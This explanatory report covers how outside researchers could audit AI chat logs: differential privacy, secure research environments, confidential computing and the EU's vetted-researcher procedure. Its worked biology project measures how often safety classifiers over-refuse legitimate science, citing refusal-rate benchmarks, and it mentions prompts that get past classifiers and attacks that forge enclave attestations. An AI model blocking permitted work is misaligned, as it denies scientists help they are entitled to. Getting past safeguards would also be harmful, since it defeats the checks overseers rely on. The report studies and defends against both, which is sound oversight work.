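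Attackers can also use subtraction to defeat minimum group sizes. In an example from Anthropic, 70% of a group of 100 conversations show low frustration and 29% show medium. Even if the system hides the number with high frustration, anyone can work out that one conversation showed it. Similarly, if a company reports 51 users in a group one day and 50 after a known person deletes their account, that person probably belonged to the group.

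### Differential privacy

Differential privacy prevents this kind of subtraction by limiting how much one person's data can affect the published results. Let *D* and *D*′ be two datasets that are identical except that one includes a certain person's data and the other doesn't. A randomised method *M* is (*ε*, *δ*)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible results *S*:

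Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*^*ε* × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + *δ*

A smaller *ε* (epsilon) means stronger privacy. The second number, *δ* (delta), allows a very small probability that the limit fails, and is zero in the strictest version. With *ε* = 0.5 and *δ* = 0, adding or removing one person can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most about 1.65, whatever else an attacker knows. If an attacker thought there was a 50% chance that the vet was in the data, the published result could raise that to at most about 62%.

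The simplest way to achieve this for a count is the Laplace mechanism. The company adds a random number from a distribution whose density at *x* is:

(1 / 2*b*) × *e*^(−|*x*| / *b*), where *b* = Δ / *ε*

Here Δ is the most that one person can change the count. The distribution peaks at zero and falls off equally on both sides. Shifting it by Δ changes its height at any point by a factor of at most *e*^*ε*, the most the definition allows.

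Suppose a company wants to publish the number of users who asked for help with a certain kind of fraud. Each user counts once, so Δ is 1. If *ε* is 0.5, the noise has a scale *b* of 2 and a standard deviation of √2 × 2, or about 2.8. The noise is between −6 and 6 about 95% of the time.

| True number of users | Published number, 95% of the time | Standard deviation as a share of the true number |
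|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | −1 to 11 | 57% |
| 50 | 44 to 56 | 5.7% |
| 10,000 | 9,994 to 10,006 | 0.03% |

The noise makes no practical difference to a count of 10,000, but with a count of 5, a researcher couldn't tell whether the number of cases had doubled or fallen to zero.

The company also has to limit each person's contribution. If it counted conversations instead of users and allowed up to 20 from each person, the standard deviation of the noise would rise to about 57. Privacy loss also adds up over repeated publications, so twelve monthly counts with *ε* = 0.5 each could use a total *ε* of 6 for someone who appeared in all of them. To keep the year's total at 0.5, the company would need noise with a standard deviation of about 34 each month.

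### Clio-like systems with formal guarantees

Tamkin and colleagues thought differential privacy would be difficult to apply to Clio because the system produces detailed written descriptions. *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to do it, developed at Google. The system adds noise when it chooses the centres of groups of conversations and again when it measures the groups' sizes, and it skips groups that appear too small. A language model then chooses up to five keywords from a fixed list for each sampled conversation. The system adds noise to the keyword counts, and another model writes the description from the most common keywords. This second model never sees the conversations, so it can't reveal other details from them even if it fails to follow its privacy instructions.

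Liu and colleagues compared Urania with a simplified copy of Clio on a public collection of chatbot conversations. At the loosest privacy setting, Urania produced about 3,700 groups and covered 72% of the topics that the simplified Clio found. At the strictest, it produced about 300 groups and covered 8%. The researchers suspected that Urania left out certain kinds of conversation altogether, but they couldn't determine which. Unusual topics seem the most likely to be left out.

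Even the strictest setting gave a fairly weak guarantee. The values of *ε* across the steps add up to about 5, which allows the probability of a result to change by a factor of almost 150. The guarantee would therefore allow an attacker to go from 50% to 99% certainty that a conversation was in the data. This is the worst case, and the actual leakage may be much smaller. But Urania had already lost most topics at a weaker level of protection than the one in the fraud example.

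Urania's privacy guarantee also applies to each conversation separately, so it is much weaker for someone who discusses the same illness in 30 conversations. Liu and colleagues left user-level guarantees to future work.

Google has since combined differential privacy with sealed hardware designed to keep even the company from viewing the data. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes this system, which Google Research calls "provably private insights". The hardware protects the conversations during the analysis, but the published results still need added noise.

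### Why rare cases are the hardest to share

Minimum group sizes are designed to hide small groups, so they also hide rare harms. If a system required at least 50 conversations in a group, a study of 250,000 conversations couldn't show a harm that occurred in one conversation in 10,000, because the sample would contain only about 25 cases. Tamkin and colleagues said that Clio was "not useful" for identifying rare but possibly very serious behaviour, such as a single case of extreme misuse.

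For its own safety investigations, Anthropic ran Clio without the minimum cluster sizes or the privacy audit. A few authorised employees could trace the results to individual accounts. Outside researchers who receive only the protected results therefore can't check how the company handles its most serious cases.

Differential privacy has the same problem, which follows from its definition. Suppose one person has tried a new kind of attack, and the system would have zero probability of reporting it without that person's data. With the data, the probability is at most *e*^*ε* × 0 + *δ*, or *δ*. If *δ* is one in a million, the system will almost certainly not report the attack, however dangerous it is.

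Additional cases help only slowly. Applying the definition once for each person shows that if *n* people tried the attack, the probability of a report is at most:

*δ* × (*e*^(*nε*) − 1) / (*e*^*ε* − 1)

With *ε* = 0.5 and *δ* = one in a million, if five people try the attack, the chance that the system reports it is at most about 17 in a million, however good the software is. At least 26 people would have to try it before that chance could reach 50%.

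A company can always publish a noisy count for a category it chose in advance, such as requests for help with nerve agents. Researchers would then know that the category existed, but they would learn little from small counts. Combining the counts into one total for a longer period helps. If the two cases a month in the earlier retention example came from different users, the noise of 2.8 would be small compared with the two-year total of 48, although researchers couldn't tell from that total when the cases occurred.

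An archive of flagged interactions also makes some rare harms easier to study in groups. If a harm occurs in one conversation in 10,000, the provider in the earlier example would have 1,000 cases among its 10 million conversations. Its classifier would catch about 950 of them, enough to meet a minimum group size of 50 if the system grouped them together. But if the harm occurred in one conversation in 10 million, there would be only one case, too few to meet that minimum.

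Rare behaviour doesn't always identify the person behind it. A short attempt to jailbreak a model may contain nothing personal, and a company could probably mask it and share it at little risk to the user. The main danger might be other people copying the jailbreak. Months of conversations about suicide are much harder to share, because the details of family, school and illness that identify someone also show how the harm developed. Masking would leave too many clues to the person's identity, and grouping records or adding noise would remove the history that researchers want to study. For these records, researchers need either permission from the people concerned or a secure environment where they can read the text but not take it away.

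## Ways to let outsiders study logs without handing them over

A company can let outside researchers study its logs without giving up control of the data. It can run an analysis for them, run code they have written, or let them read the records in a secure processing environment, a controlled computer system from which they can't remove data. The least restrictive option is to give them a copy under contract. The more tightly a company controls the data, the harder it is for researchers to find out whether anything is missing.

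### Four access arrangements

| Arrangement | Who could cheat, and how | What would reveal it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company runs the analysis | The company, by choosing favourable data or methods | Comparison with independent data | Company staff time, and researchers' dependence on those staff |
| Researchers submit code and receive checked results | The company, by removing records before the code runs | Test records that researchers created themselves | Dummy data, software and people to check results |
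| Researchers read records in a secure environment | The company, by removing records; a researcher, by photographing the screen | Test records; monitoring of the environment | Running the environment, vetting readers and checking results |
| Researchers receive a copy under contract | A researcher, by passing it on or identifying people | Perhaps nothing, until the data appears elsewhere | A privacy risk that lasts as long as the copy |

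Some companies prefer to do the analysis themselves. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Pierri, Araujo and colleagues, 2025) reports that several online platforms, in meetings about the EU's data-access rules, were reluctant to share data directly. One suggestion was that researchers would state their hypotheses and the platforms would test them. Pierri and colleagues objected that industry research often favours the industry.

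Submitting code gives researchers more control over the method. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes a trial at the French video site Dailymotion, which used software from the nonprofit OpenMined. Dailymotion put its data on a secure server and gave outside researchers mock data to develop their code. It then reviewed their question and code, ran the code on the real data, and sent back the answer. The answer was that its algorithm did not disproportionately promote sexually suggestive videos. The researchers never saw the real data, so the two sides avoided a long legal review. But Dailymotion could have refused the question, as could every other company that had used the system by then.

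OpenSAFELY does something similar with the health records of more than 99% of England's population. Researchers write their code on dummy data, and a public log records every line that runs on the real records. The log discourages researchers from trying many analyses and reporting only the most striking. Nab, Schaffer and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *OpenSAFELY* that problems can take longer to solve when researchers can't see the data. OpenSAFELY also excludes free text, which makes up most of a chat log. Researchers could have a language model label conversations, but they couldn't check its labels without reading some of the conversations.

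Secure environments usually let outside researchers study logs without receiving copies. Researchers log in to a remote desktop, read and analyse the records there, and take away only approved results. A dishonest researcher could still memorise or photograph records, so these environments need researcher vetting and penalties for misuse as well as technical controls.

With their own copy, researchers can also keep their questions private. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that people have particularly overlooked evaluators' need for privacy from the company. A company that sees the researchers' code knows what they are looking for and can prepare a response. But if researchers misuse their copy, the company can only use a contract to punish them afterwards. In the Cambridge Analytica scandal, an academic collected data on millions of Facebook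 users through an app and passed it to a political consultancy, in breach of Facebook's rules.

### The missing half of Facebook's users

These arrangements can fail even when both sides have agreed to them. Through a research programme called Social Science One, Facebook gave academics data on how people interacted with links on its site. They had used it for about two years when Facebook admitted in September 2021 that the data covered only about half of its US users, leaving out those with no detectable political leanings, according to The New York Times' *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* (2021).

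Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino found the error because the data didn't match Facebook's published report on its most widely viewed content, according to Tech Newsday's *Facebook Provides Researchers Probing Site Incomplete Data* (2021). Facebook apologised to the researchers and blamed a "technical error", Engadget reported.

The error had made Facebook look worse than it was. An *Addendum* by Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022) reran one of their own studies with the corrected data, and the share of clicks going to fake news fell from 10% to 7%. But the share was only 2.5% in a representative sample of web users. The dataset excluded links with fewer than 100 public shares, which inflated the figure because people were more likely to share fake news publicly. In this study, the 100-share minimum distorted the result more than the missing users did. An AI company that hides small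 groups should tell researchers how much traffic it has left out.

Researchers could test for missing records by sending harmless messages from ordinary accounts before the study, then checking whether those messages appear in the company's full list of records. The earlier formula for finding rare harms in a sample also gives the chance of noticing a gap. If users are missing at random, ten test accounts would have a 99.9% chance of revealing that half are missing, and 59 would have a 95% chance of revealing that 5% are. But Facebook's missing users weren't a random half, so ten test accounts that all followed politics would have appeared in the data and revealed no gap.

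### "Independence by permission"

For its studies of the 2020 US election, Meta, Facebook's parent company, ran the analyses itself and let academics direct them. Facebook (2020) promised not to restrict their questions or conclusions. Meta could reject a study design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons, and the academic lead authors had the final say over the text, according to UT Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms* (2023). Meta paid for the research, but the academics took no money from the company. They could inspect the code and watch Meta's researchers run it, but they couldn't access individual users' raw data.

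Michael Wagner, a journalism professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, observed the project for more than 500 hours. He judged the research rigorous and trustworthy but called it "independence by permission" and thought other companies should not copy the arrangement. In an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, Wagner described what had gone wrong when one team asked for data on who followed whom. Meta refused, but after a journal accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher remarked that the team could have used another kind of network data, which a different team was using. Wagner couldn't tell whether Meta had withheld information or the two sides had misunderstood each other.

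Meta also influenced which results came out first, by recommending that the work start with the experiments its researchers expected to show the smallest effects. These were also the quickest to analyse, so the advice may have been innocent. But many of the resulting headlines suggested that Facebook wasn't to blame for political polarisation. In *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media*, Meta (2023) insisted that the academics had "full operational and intellectual independence throughout".

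The most serious criticism came a year later and concerned an experiment that ran from September 24 to December 23, 2020, comparing Facebook's usual feed with one that showed the newest posts first. The share of content from untrustworthy sources was 40.9% lower in the usual feed. But Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, pointed out that Meta had made 63 emergency changes to the feed during the experiment, which the published study didn't report. Using other data from Meta, they estimated that untrustworthy sources' share of news views had fallen by about 24% around that time. Facebook's ordinary algorithm may therefore have filtered out much less untrustworthy content than the study suggested. Bagchi and colleagues acknowledged that they measured untrustworthy content differently from the study and that the dates didn't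 match exactly.

Meta told the editor of *Science*, which published the study, that it had been open about the changes, according to Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*. The researchers replied that they had compared the new feed only with the algorithm in use at the time, and that their overall conclusions still held. Wagner said Facebook had announced the changes publicly but the researchers hadn't discussed them much. Knowing about the changes would have been of limited help, because Meta hasn't published the exact timing and effects of most of them.

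Bagchi and colleagues could check the study because they had a separate dataset, and Meta had no right to review their work. It was the Social Science One dataset that had once omitted half of US users. Facebook hasn't updated it since 2022, so nobody can use it to run the same check on a later election.

### One project from start to finish

An outside team that wants to measure how often an AI company's biology classifier flags legitimate science can learn something without logs by running its own test prompts. *RefusalBench* (Weidener and Brkić, 2026) gave 19 models the same 141 biology prompts and found refusal rates from 0.1% to 94.6%. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* found refusal rates from 7% to 74% on routine research tasks, and in most set-ups the provider's API blocked more tasks than the model itself refused. But these rates depend on which tasks the testers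 wrote. To find out how often working scientists run into the classifier, the team has to read real conversations, which requires a secure environment.

The research team first applies to an independent body, which checks its expertise, funding and conflicts of interest. For ChatGPT in the EU, a national regulator does this. A university ethics committee then considers the users, who haven't agreed to take part. It might require the company to tell users about the research, or exclude some kinds of conversation. It also decides in advance what researchers should do if they find a plan to hurt someone, so that no one has to decide alone.

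Before seeing any data, the team publishes a plan that defines legitimate science. That definition may differ from the company's definition of a correct flag. For example, even after August's retraining, Anthropic still intends its classifier to catch requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, including those from legitimate scientists. *BioTIER* (2026), which tested 52 models, concludes that the threshold between benign and dangerous biology still needs to be better defined. The team therefore labels each conversation under both definitions. It also reports results for consumer and specialist products separately, because *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) argues that an open consumer assistant shouldn't have to meet the same standard as a controlled platform for verified scientists.

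To draw the sample, the company lists all its biology conversations from a month that ended before it knew about the study, so it cannot have adjusted the classifier to improve the result. The independent body then picks the random numbers that select conversations from the list, and the company immediately copies those conversations.

Suppose the list has 200,000 conversations, of which the classifier flagged 20,000. The team reads 1,000 flagged and 1,000 unflagged conversations. It judges 700 of the flagged ones to be legitimate science, which implies 14,000 in the month. Homework and health questions are more common among the unflagged conversations, and the team judges 300 of the 1,000 it read to be legitimate science, which implies 54,000. The classifier therefore flagged 14,000 of 68,000 legitimate conversations, or about 21%, with a margin of about two percentage points. A critic could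 accurately report that 70% of the flagged conversations were legitimate science, so the team has to publish both figures and explain the difference.

Two biologists label each conversation independently inside the environment. At first they see only the text before any flag, because a fallback answer would reveal what the classifier had decided. The team then measures how far they agree beyond chance, using Cohen's kappa:

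*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of conversations on which the two biologists agree, and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance. If each biologist calls 70% of the flagged conversations legitimate, they would agree on 58% by chance (0.7² + 0.3²). If they agree on 90%, kappa is 0.76, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. A third biologist decides the disputed cases. At five minutes per conversation, the first two biologists need about 333 hours in total.

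Before the team's results leave the environment, other people have to check them. The Bennett Institute's *Output checking helps to keep private data safe* (2025) describes OpenSAFELY's process, which would work here. The researchers first check their own tables and explain them on a form. Two trained checkers who have passed an exam then independently approve each file, ask for changes or reject it. Most checks take less than 30 minutes, and most requests get an answer within seven days.

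The checkers mainly look for small numbers. OpenSAFELY's *Applying statistical disclosure control* tells researchers to remove averages that describe seven or fewer people, and most maximum and minimum values. HBS (2026), which manages access to health data in Northern Ireland, prohibits counts below 10 and can take up to 20 working days to clear final results. If the biology team found only six mistaken flags in toxicology, it might have to combine them with those from another field. It would also have to paraphrase any conversation it wanted to use as an example.

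The company can then read the draft and point out errors or private information, but it can't veto publication. Nicholas also wanted companies to let researchers share the underlying data with peer reviewers, under suitable safeguards. The reviewers could log in to the same environment. It would keep the sample for, say, a year so that others could check the labels, and then delete the text.

The team publishes its code and records the software versions it used. Nab and colleagues cite a study of shared research code in which 74% of R files failed to run. After the environment deletes the conversations, other researchers can rerun the calculation from the saved labels, but nobody can check whether the labels were right.

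### What confidential computing adds

When a company runs the analysis, researchers normally have to trust that it ran the agreed program. Confidential computing can give them evidence that it did. Some processors can set aside a protected area with encrypted memory, called a secure enclave or trusted execution environment. It is designed to stop even the person who controls the rest of the machine from reading the data inside.

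The chip also signs a statement containing a fingerprint of the program, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program. In remote attestation, a researcher on another computer checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the program both sides approved. If the signature is valid and the fingerprints match, the enclave should be running the approved program.

OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute tried this with a test of biology knowledge. The enclave was meant to hide the institute's questions from Anthropic and the model from the institute, and it ran only code that both had approved. Once they had set it up, the test took less than two hours. But the model was GPT-2, an old public model from OpenAI, and the questions were public too, so neither side was risking a secret. Beers and Toner said that running large modern models this way would require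 significant engineering work.

*Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes how Google studies its Recorder app by processing transcripts inside sealed hardware called an enclave. A small language model in the enclave sorts the transcripts by topic, and only totals with noise added come out. Outsiders can inspect the code and check that Google runs it, but nobody can read the transcripts to check the model's labels against them.

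Attestation also doesn't verify the data. If a company deletes embarrassing conversations before loading the rest, the enclave will still produce a valid statement. The company could make later deletions detectable by publishing a fingerprint of each day's logs and keeping a separate record of deletions users requested. The fingerprints wouldn't reveal conversations the company never logged, but researchers might detect such gaps by sending test messages and checking whether they appear in the logs.

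The hardware has weaknesses too. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) showed that someone with physical access to a server and less than $1,000 of equipment could forge attestations. The attacker also needs control of the operating system, according to *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025). An AI company has both kinds of access in its own data centre, though few outside hackers do. Intel and AMD don't promise to prevent physical attacks, so researchers still have to trust whoever operates the machines. Using a data centre that belongs to neither the company nor the researchers could reduce this problem.

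An approved program can also leak data by mistake, for example by printing a conversation in an error message, so somebody still has to check the results. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk about OpenAI's work in this area, Tetali lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the remaining challenges. Each update changes the program's fingerprint, so researchers would have to inspect the new version before trusting it.

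### When the text itself is dangerous

Instructions for growing a pathogen remain dangerous to share even after every name is removed from the conversation. An archive of flagged biology conversations could bring together the methods people have tried and any dangerous answers that got past the safeguards. A checker trained only in privacy might approve a table that includes a working jailbreak. The biology project therefore needs someone with biosecurity expertise to decide who can read which conversations and to check the results before release.

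One approach is tiered access, which limits what each person can see. The whole team might see the counts, its biologists might see the routine conversations, and only a few people might see the most dangerous ones. LatchBio's benchmark labelled its tasks by biosafety level, type of biological agent and type of request, and a company could sort its logs the same way. *BioSecBench-Refusal* found that models tended to react to a request's wording, so they could refuse a harmless task and miss a hazard hidden in a protein structure file. A keyword filter would have the same weakness, so the company shouldn't rely on one to sort its logs, and conversations with unexamined attachments should start in the most restricted tier.

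Security screening instead limits who can take part, by checking people's identity, employment and background. It suits projects where everyone has to read the full text. But screening can be slow, and it may exclude foreign researchers, or the company's critics if the company controls the screening. It also doesn't limit the damage if a screened researcher makes a mistake or somebody steals their password.

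Tiers can greatly reduce how many people need screening. If 2% of the 2,000 conversations in the biology project were in the most dangerous tier, two screened biologists could each label all 40 in less than four hours. Their labels would count towards the totals, so the rest of the team could calculate the error rate without reading those conversations.

Anthropic already checks some scientists' credentials through its Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives professionals access to Claude models with looser biology safeguards. The same checks could help identify people qualified to read the logs, but acceptance into that program shouldn't automatically let someone read other people's conversations. If Anthropic alone decided who qualified, it would also be choosing its own auditors.

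If the team finds a prompt that reliably gets past the classifier, it should report the prompt to the company privately and leave the wording out of its paper. It should also agree on a publication date in advance, so the company can't delay the findings indefinitely by leaving the weakness unfixed.

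## The EU procedure for vetted researchers, now extended to ChatGPT

A company can usually refuse to let outsiders study its logs, but under Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a national regulator can order the largest online services to give approved researchers unpublished data. ChatGPT came under these rules on August 31, 2026, and OpenAI has to comply from January 2027. It is unclear whether researchers will be able to use the procedure to read flagged chats, and some of the records may no longer exist by the time the regulator decides.

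### Three kinds of access

Article 40 applies to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, once the European Commission has designated them as very large online platforms or very large online search engines (VLOSEs). It gives different rights to regulators, vetted researchers and other researchers.

Paragraph 1 lets regulators demand the data they need to check whether a company is obeying the DSA. These regulators are the Commission and the Digital Services Coordinator of the country where the company has its EU base. For ChatGPT, the coordinator is Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. Paragraph 3 also lets regulators make the company explain how its algorithms work.

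Paragraph 4 gives vetted researchers access to data that isn't public. A coordinator approves them for one project at a time. They can use the data only to study "systemic risks in the Union" or to assess the company's measures against those risks.

Paragraph 12 covers data that is already public on the service, which researchers request directly from the company. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that these researchers don't need vetting and can work for nonprofits. On ChatGPT, this data might include conversations that users have published through shared links, but it wouldn't include private chats. Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* tells researchers to check whether public data would be enough before they apply for other data.

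### From the data catalogue to the data

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) sets out the procedure for paragraph 4. It is a delegated act, a set of detailed rules that the European Commission adopts under a power the main law gives it. It took effect on October 29, 2025.

The process begins with a data catalogue, which each company has to publish. It describes the data that researchers can request and suggests how they could access it. The catalogue should cover data on the risks identified in the company's own yearly assessment. It doesn't have to be complete, and researchers can request data that it leaves out. OpenAI therefore couldn't stop researchers from requesting its abuse-monitoring logs by omitting them from the catalogue. But if it did omit them, applicants would have to guess what the logs contained, which would make it harder to explain why they needed them.

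Researchers apply through an online portal run by the Commission, either to the coordinator in the company's country or to the one in their own. Their own coordinator can only give an initial assessment, and the coordinator in the company's country makes the decision. Coimisiún na Meán encourages researchers based in the EU to apply to the coordinator in their own country because it expects many applications.

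Applicants must show that they belong to a research organisation and are independent of commercial interests. They must disclose their funding and promise to publish the results free of charge. They must also explain why they need the data, which period it should cover, what the privacy and security risks are, and how they would prevent them.

The coordinator has 80 working days to decide, though it can take longer if it gives reasons and sets a new date. It must explain any rejection. If it approves the application, it sends the company a reasoned request that sets the start and end dates for access and the conditions for using the data. The coordinator can require a secure processing environment, whose operator must give each researcher a separate login, record who accessed what, and provide enough computing power for the project. The coordinator also publishes an overview of the request,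 so later applicants can see what it has granted.

The company then has 15 days to ask for changes. Under Article 40, it can do so only if it doesn't have access to the data, or if sharing the data would seriously endanger the security of the service or confidential information such as trade secrets. The company must propose an alternative, and the coordinator has another 15 days to decide.

Recital 21 of the delegated act explains how coordinators should treat these grounds. A company may lack access because the data doesn't exist or because encryption prevents it from reading the data, and the coordinator has to consider whether the problem is permanent. Commercial considerations don't automatically justify a refusal, but they can justify stricter conditions. OpenAI couldn't withhold its logs just because competitors would find them valuable, though it could argue for keeping them in a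 secure environment. If OpenAI has already deleted a flagged chat, or if only a business customer holds the encryption key, it has a good reason to ask for an amendment.

A company that disagrees with the coordinator's decision has five working days to request mediation. The coordinator doesn't have to take part, and the company pays the full cost. The two sides have 20 working days to choose a mediator and begin, and the mediation can last up to 40 more. If they don't agree, the coordinator's decision stands. Either side can go to court at any point.

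Along with the data, the company must provide the documents researchers need to understand it, such as codebooks and changelogs. For flagged interactions, a good changelog would show when the company retrained a classifier or changed a threshold. The company can't hinder the research by adding its own rules on how researchers store or delete the data, or by stopping them from using standard analysis software, unless the reasoned request mentions those restrictions.

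### The legal basis for sharing personal data

According to recital 30 of the delegated act, Article 40(4) creates a legal obligation, which gives the company a legal basis under the GDPR for sharing personal data. OpenAI would therefore not need users' consent to share the data specified in a reasoned request. If the data reveals something sensitive, such as a user's health or politics, the act relies on the GDPR's exception for substantial public interest.

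Under recital 15, researchers can use a task in the public interest or legitimate interests as their legal basis. For sensitive data, they can rely on the exceptions for substantial public interest or research. The coordinator checks what the application says about these grounds and can consult the data-protection authority. Researchers must also carry out a data protection impact assessment if their work is likely to create a high risk for the people in the data, as a study of private chats about suicide or crime almost certainly would.

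The company's legal obligation covers only the data that a coordinator has requested. It gives the company no basis for storing millions of conversations in case a researcher asks for them later. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, adopted its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) in September. The guidelines have no section on Article 40, but they suggest that holding less personal data can help a company reduce systemic risks. A company could therefore present early deletion as a safety measure, even though it would destroy evidence about other risks.

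### What has happened to applications so far

Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe one of the earliest attempts in *If at first you don't succeed*. On October 28, 2025, the day the portal opened, their team of three from two Dutch universities applied for TikTok data to study paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election. Besides posts, they requested content that users had reported and TikTok's internal guidelines for enforcing its rules. For a chatbot, the nearest equivalents would be flagged chats and the instructions given to reviewers.

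Coimisiún na Meán rejected the application on February 19, 2026, because it failed five of the seven criteria. The researchers failed one through a simple mistake, because the documents proving that they worked full time at universities weren't in an official language of the Irish regulator. They had applied through the Dutch regulator and expected Dutch law to apply, but the decision fell under Irish law and the Dutch assessment was only advisory. The other four failures were harder to fix. Coimisiún na Meán found that the researchers hadn't said enough about their independence from commercial interests, their security measures, their reasons for needing the data and the period it covered, or what they could publish without revealing personal data.

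Goanta and Iamnitchi had used the same security standards in successful grant applications. They concluded that an Article 40 application is a legal procedure that a university should prepare with its lawyers, security staff and data-protection officer from the start. This will favour large universities. The rejection doesn't establish that reported content is off limits, since the application failed for several other reasons.

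They also warned that a contract could prevent a team from showing the data to anyone else, including peer reviewers. Applicants would be wise to ask at the start for conditions that let reviewers into the secure environment.

By May 19, 2026, coordinators had received 49 applications, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Most were for social media data, and some concerned AI features. The coordinators were still assessing them, and no researcher had yet received data through the procedure. The law firm Matheson, which advises companies on the procedure, reported in 2026 that Coimisiún na Meán had not yet used its power to request data.

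Accounts from September conflict over whether any vetted access had been approved. Vermeulen and Lemoine wrote on September 4 that the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch was already using it to study whether Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in search results, threaten media pluralism by reducing visits to news sites. But Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS told a conference on September 16 that coordinators had not approved any application under paragraph 4, according to Bruns's notes in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026). AlgorithmWatch may have applied without yet receiving approval, or Weller may not have known about a recent decision.

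The AlgorithmWatch project is the closest precedent for a study of ChatGPT because it concerns answers that an AI model writes from search results. Researchers could learn a lot about lost visits from counts of searches and clicks, but they would have to read a flagged chat to judge whether a classifier was right to flag it.

Weller also described the companies' data catalogues as underdeveloped and superficial. Coordinators question applicants over several rounds before considering approval. A study of several services needs a separate application for each one, so a team comparing ChatGPT's answers with Google's would have to apply twice.

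These are the results of the procedure's first year, and coordinators may get faster as they publish guidance and decide more cases. The Commission is responsible for making companies comply, and it has already enforced the separate duty to share public data, including by fining the social network X. But nobody knows yet how a company will respond to a reasoned request for its most sensitive records.

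### ChatGPT's designation

ChatGPT was the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA (Stanciuc, 2026, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*). The Commission classified it as a very large online search engine. OpenAI had reported that an average of about 159.1 million people in the EU used ChatGPT's search function each month (Southern, 2026, *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*). That is about three and a half times the threshold for designation.

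The European Commission has given OpenAI four months, until January 2027, to comply with the Digital Services Act (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). Stanciuc instead gave the deadline as the end of November. OpenAI will have to assess and reduce systemic risks, submit to a yearly independent audit and give vetted researchers access to data. If it breaks the rules, the Commission can fine it up to 6% of its global annual revenue.

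OpenAI's risk assessment will affect what researchers can easily request, because the data catalogue should reflect the risks the company identifies. If the assessment covers only web search, the catalogue may omit flagged chats.

### Whether flagged chats are within reach

The main uncertainty is whether a designation based on search also covers ordinary conversation. The Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine, and OpenAI didn't contest this (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026, *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part*). *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (Stan, 2026) cites a Politico report that the designation doesn't cover most of the chatbot's conversations. For example, the DSA should apply when someone asks ChatGPT to list the candidates in a local election, but it may not apply if the person then discusses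 whom to vote for.

Vermeulen and Lemoine thought the question was still open. They noted that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not its private messaging, which suggests that ordinary chat could be excluded. But Article 34 requires a company to assess risks from the designated service and its "related systems", and they argued that ChatGPT's chat function could count as a related system.

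That argument is strongest for conversations that mix the two functions. ChatGPT automatically searches the web for some messages and writes the results into its answers. Suppose a user asks about a medicine, ChatGPT looks it up, and the user's next five messages are about taking an overdose. ChatGPT might answer those without searching again, and a researcher who received only the first exchange couldn't tell what the search had led to. The argument is much weaker for someone who confides in ChatGPT for months without triggering a search.

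A coordinator could therefore approve access to conversations that included a search and refuse the rest. Researchers might do best to request the search conversations first. But an error rate based on them wouldn't necessarily apply to ChatGPT as a whole, because people who want current facts probably make different requests than people who want company or help with code.

Recital 13 of the delegated act lists examples of data that researchers can request, including "archives or repositories documenting moderated content, including accounts". A log of prompts that OpenAI flagged or blocked fits that description quite well. The recital also mentions data on moderation systems and their changelogs, which could include a classifier's history.

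OpenAI might object that the DSA defines content moderation as action against material that users provide, which would include a user's prompt but not necessarily the model's answer. The recital only gives examples, so this objection wouldn't settle whether researchers could have the answers too. OpenAI might also offer statistics instead of conversations. Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, points out that neither the DSA nor the delegated act defines "data", and argues that platform companies use this gap to reduce the term to aggregated, anonymised datasets that they have chosen in advance.

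Researchers must also connect their project to one of the DSA's systemic risks. Most kinds of flagged chat fit at least one, though each raises a different difficulty.

| Subject of the flagged chats | Possible systemic risk | Likely difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | Users' mental and physical well-being, harm to minors | Many of the conversations may involve no search |
| Sexual material involving children | Illegal content, harm to minors | A private chat may not count as "dissemination", and researchers could face legal liability |
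| Cyberattacks and biological weapons | Public security | The text itself may be dangerous |
| False claims about elections | Electoral processes | Researchers can partly study this with their own test questions |
| Harmless requests that a classifier blocked | Fundamental rights, including freedom of information | OpenAI may say that outsiders can test this without reading users' chats |

Researchers could instead ask to evaluate OpenAI's safeguards, since Article 40 also covers research on whether a company's measures against systemic risks work. If OpenAI's risk assessment lists its classifiers among these measures, researchers have a good reason to check how often the classifiers are wrong.

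The coordinator has to decide whether reading private chats is proportionate. Olaizola Rosenblat noted that users can reveal their job, location, health concerns and political leanings in a single session. The delegated act requires the coordinator to consider these users' interests as well as the company's. Under recital 13, the coordinator also has to consider whether researchers could get the same data elsewhere.

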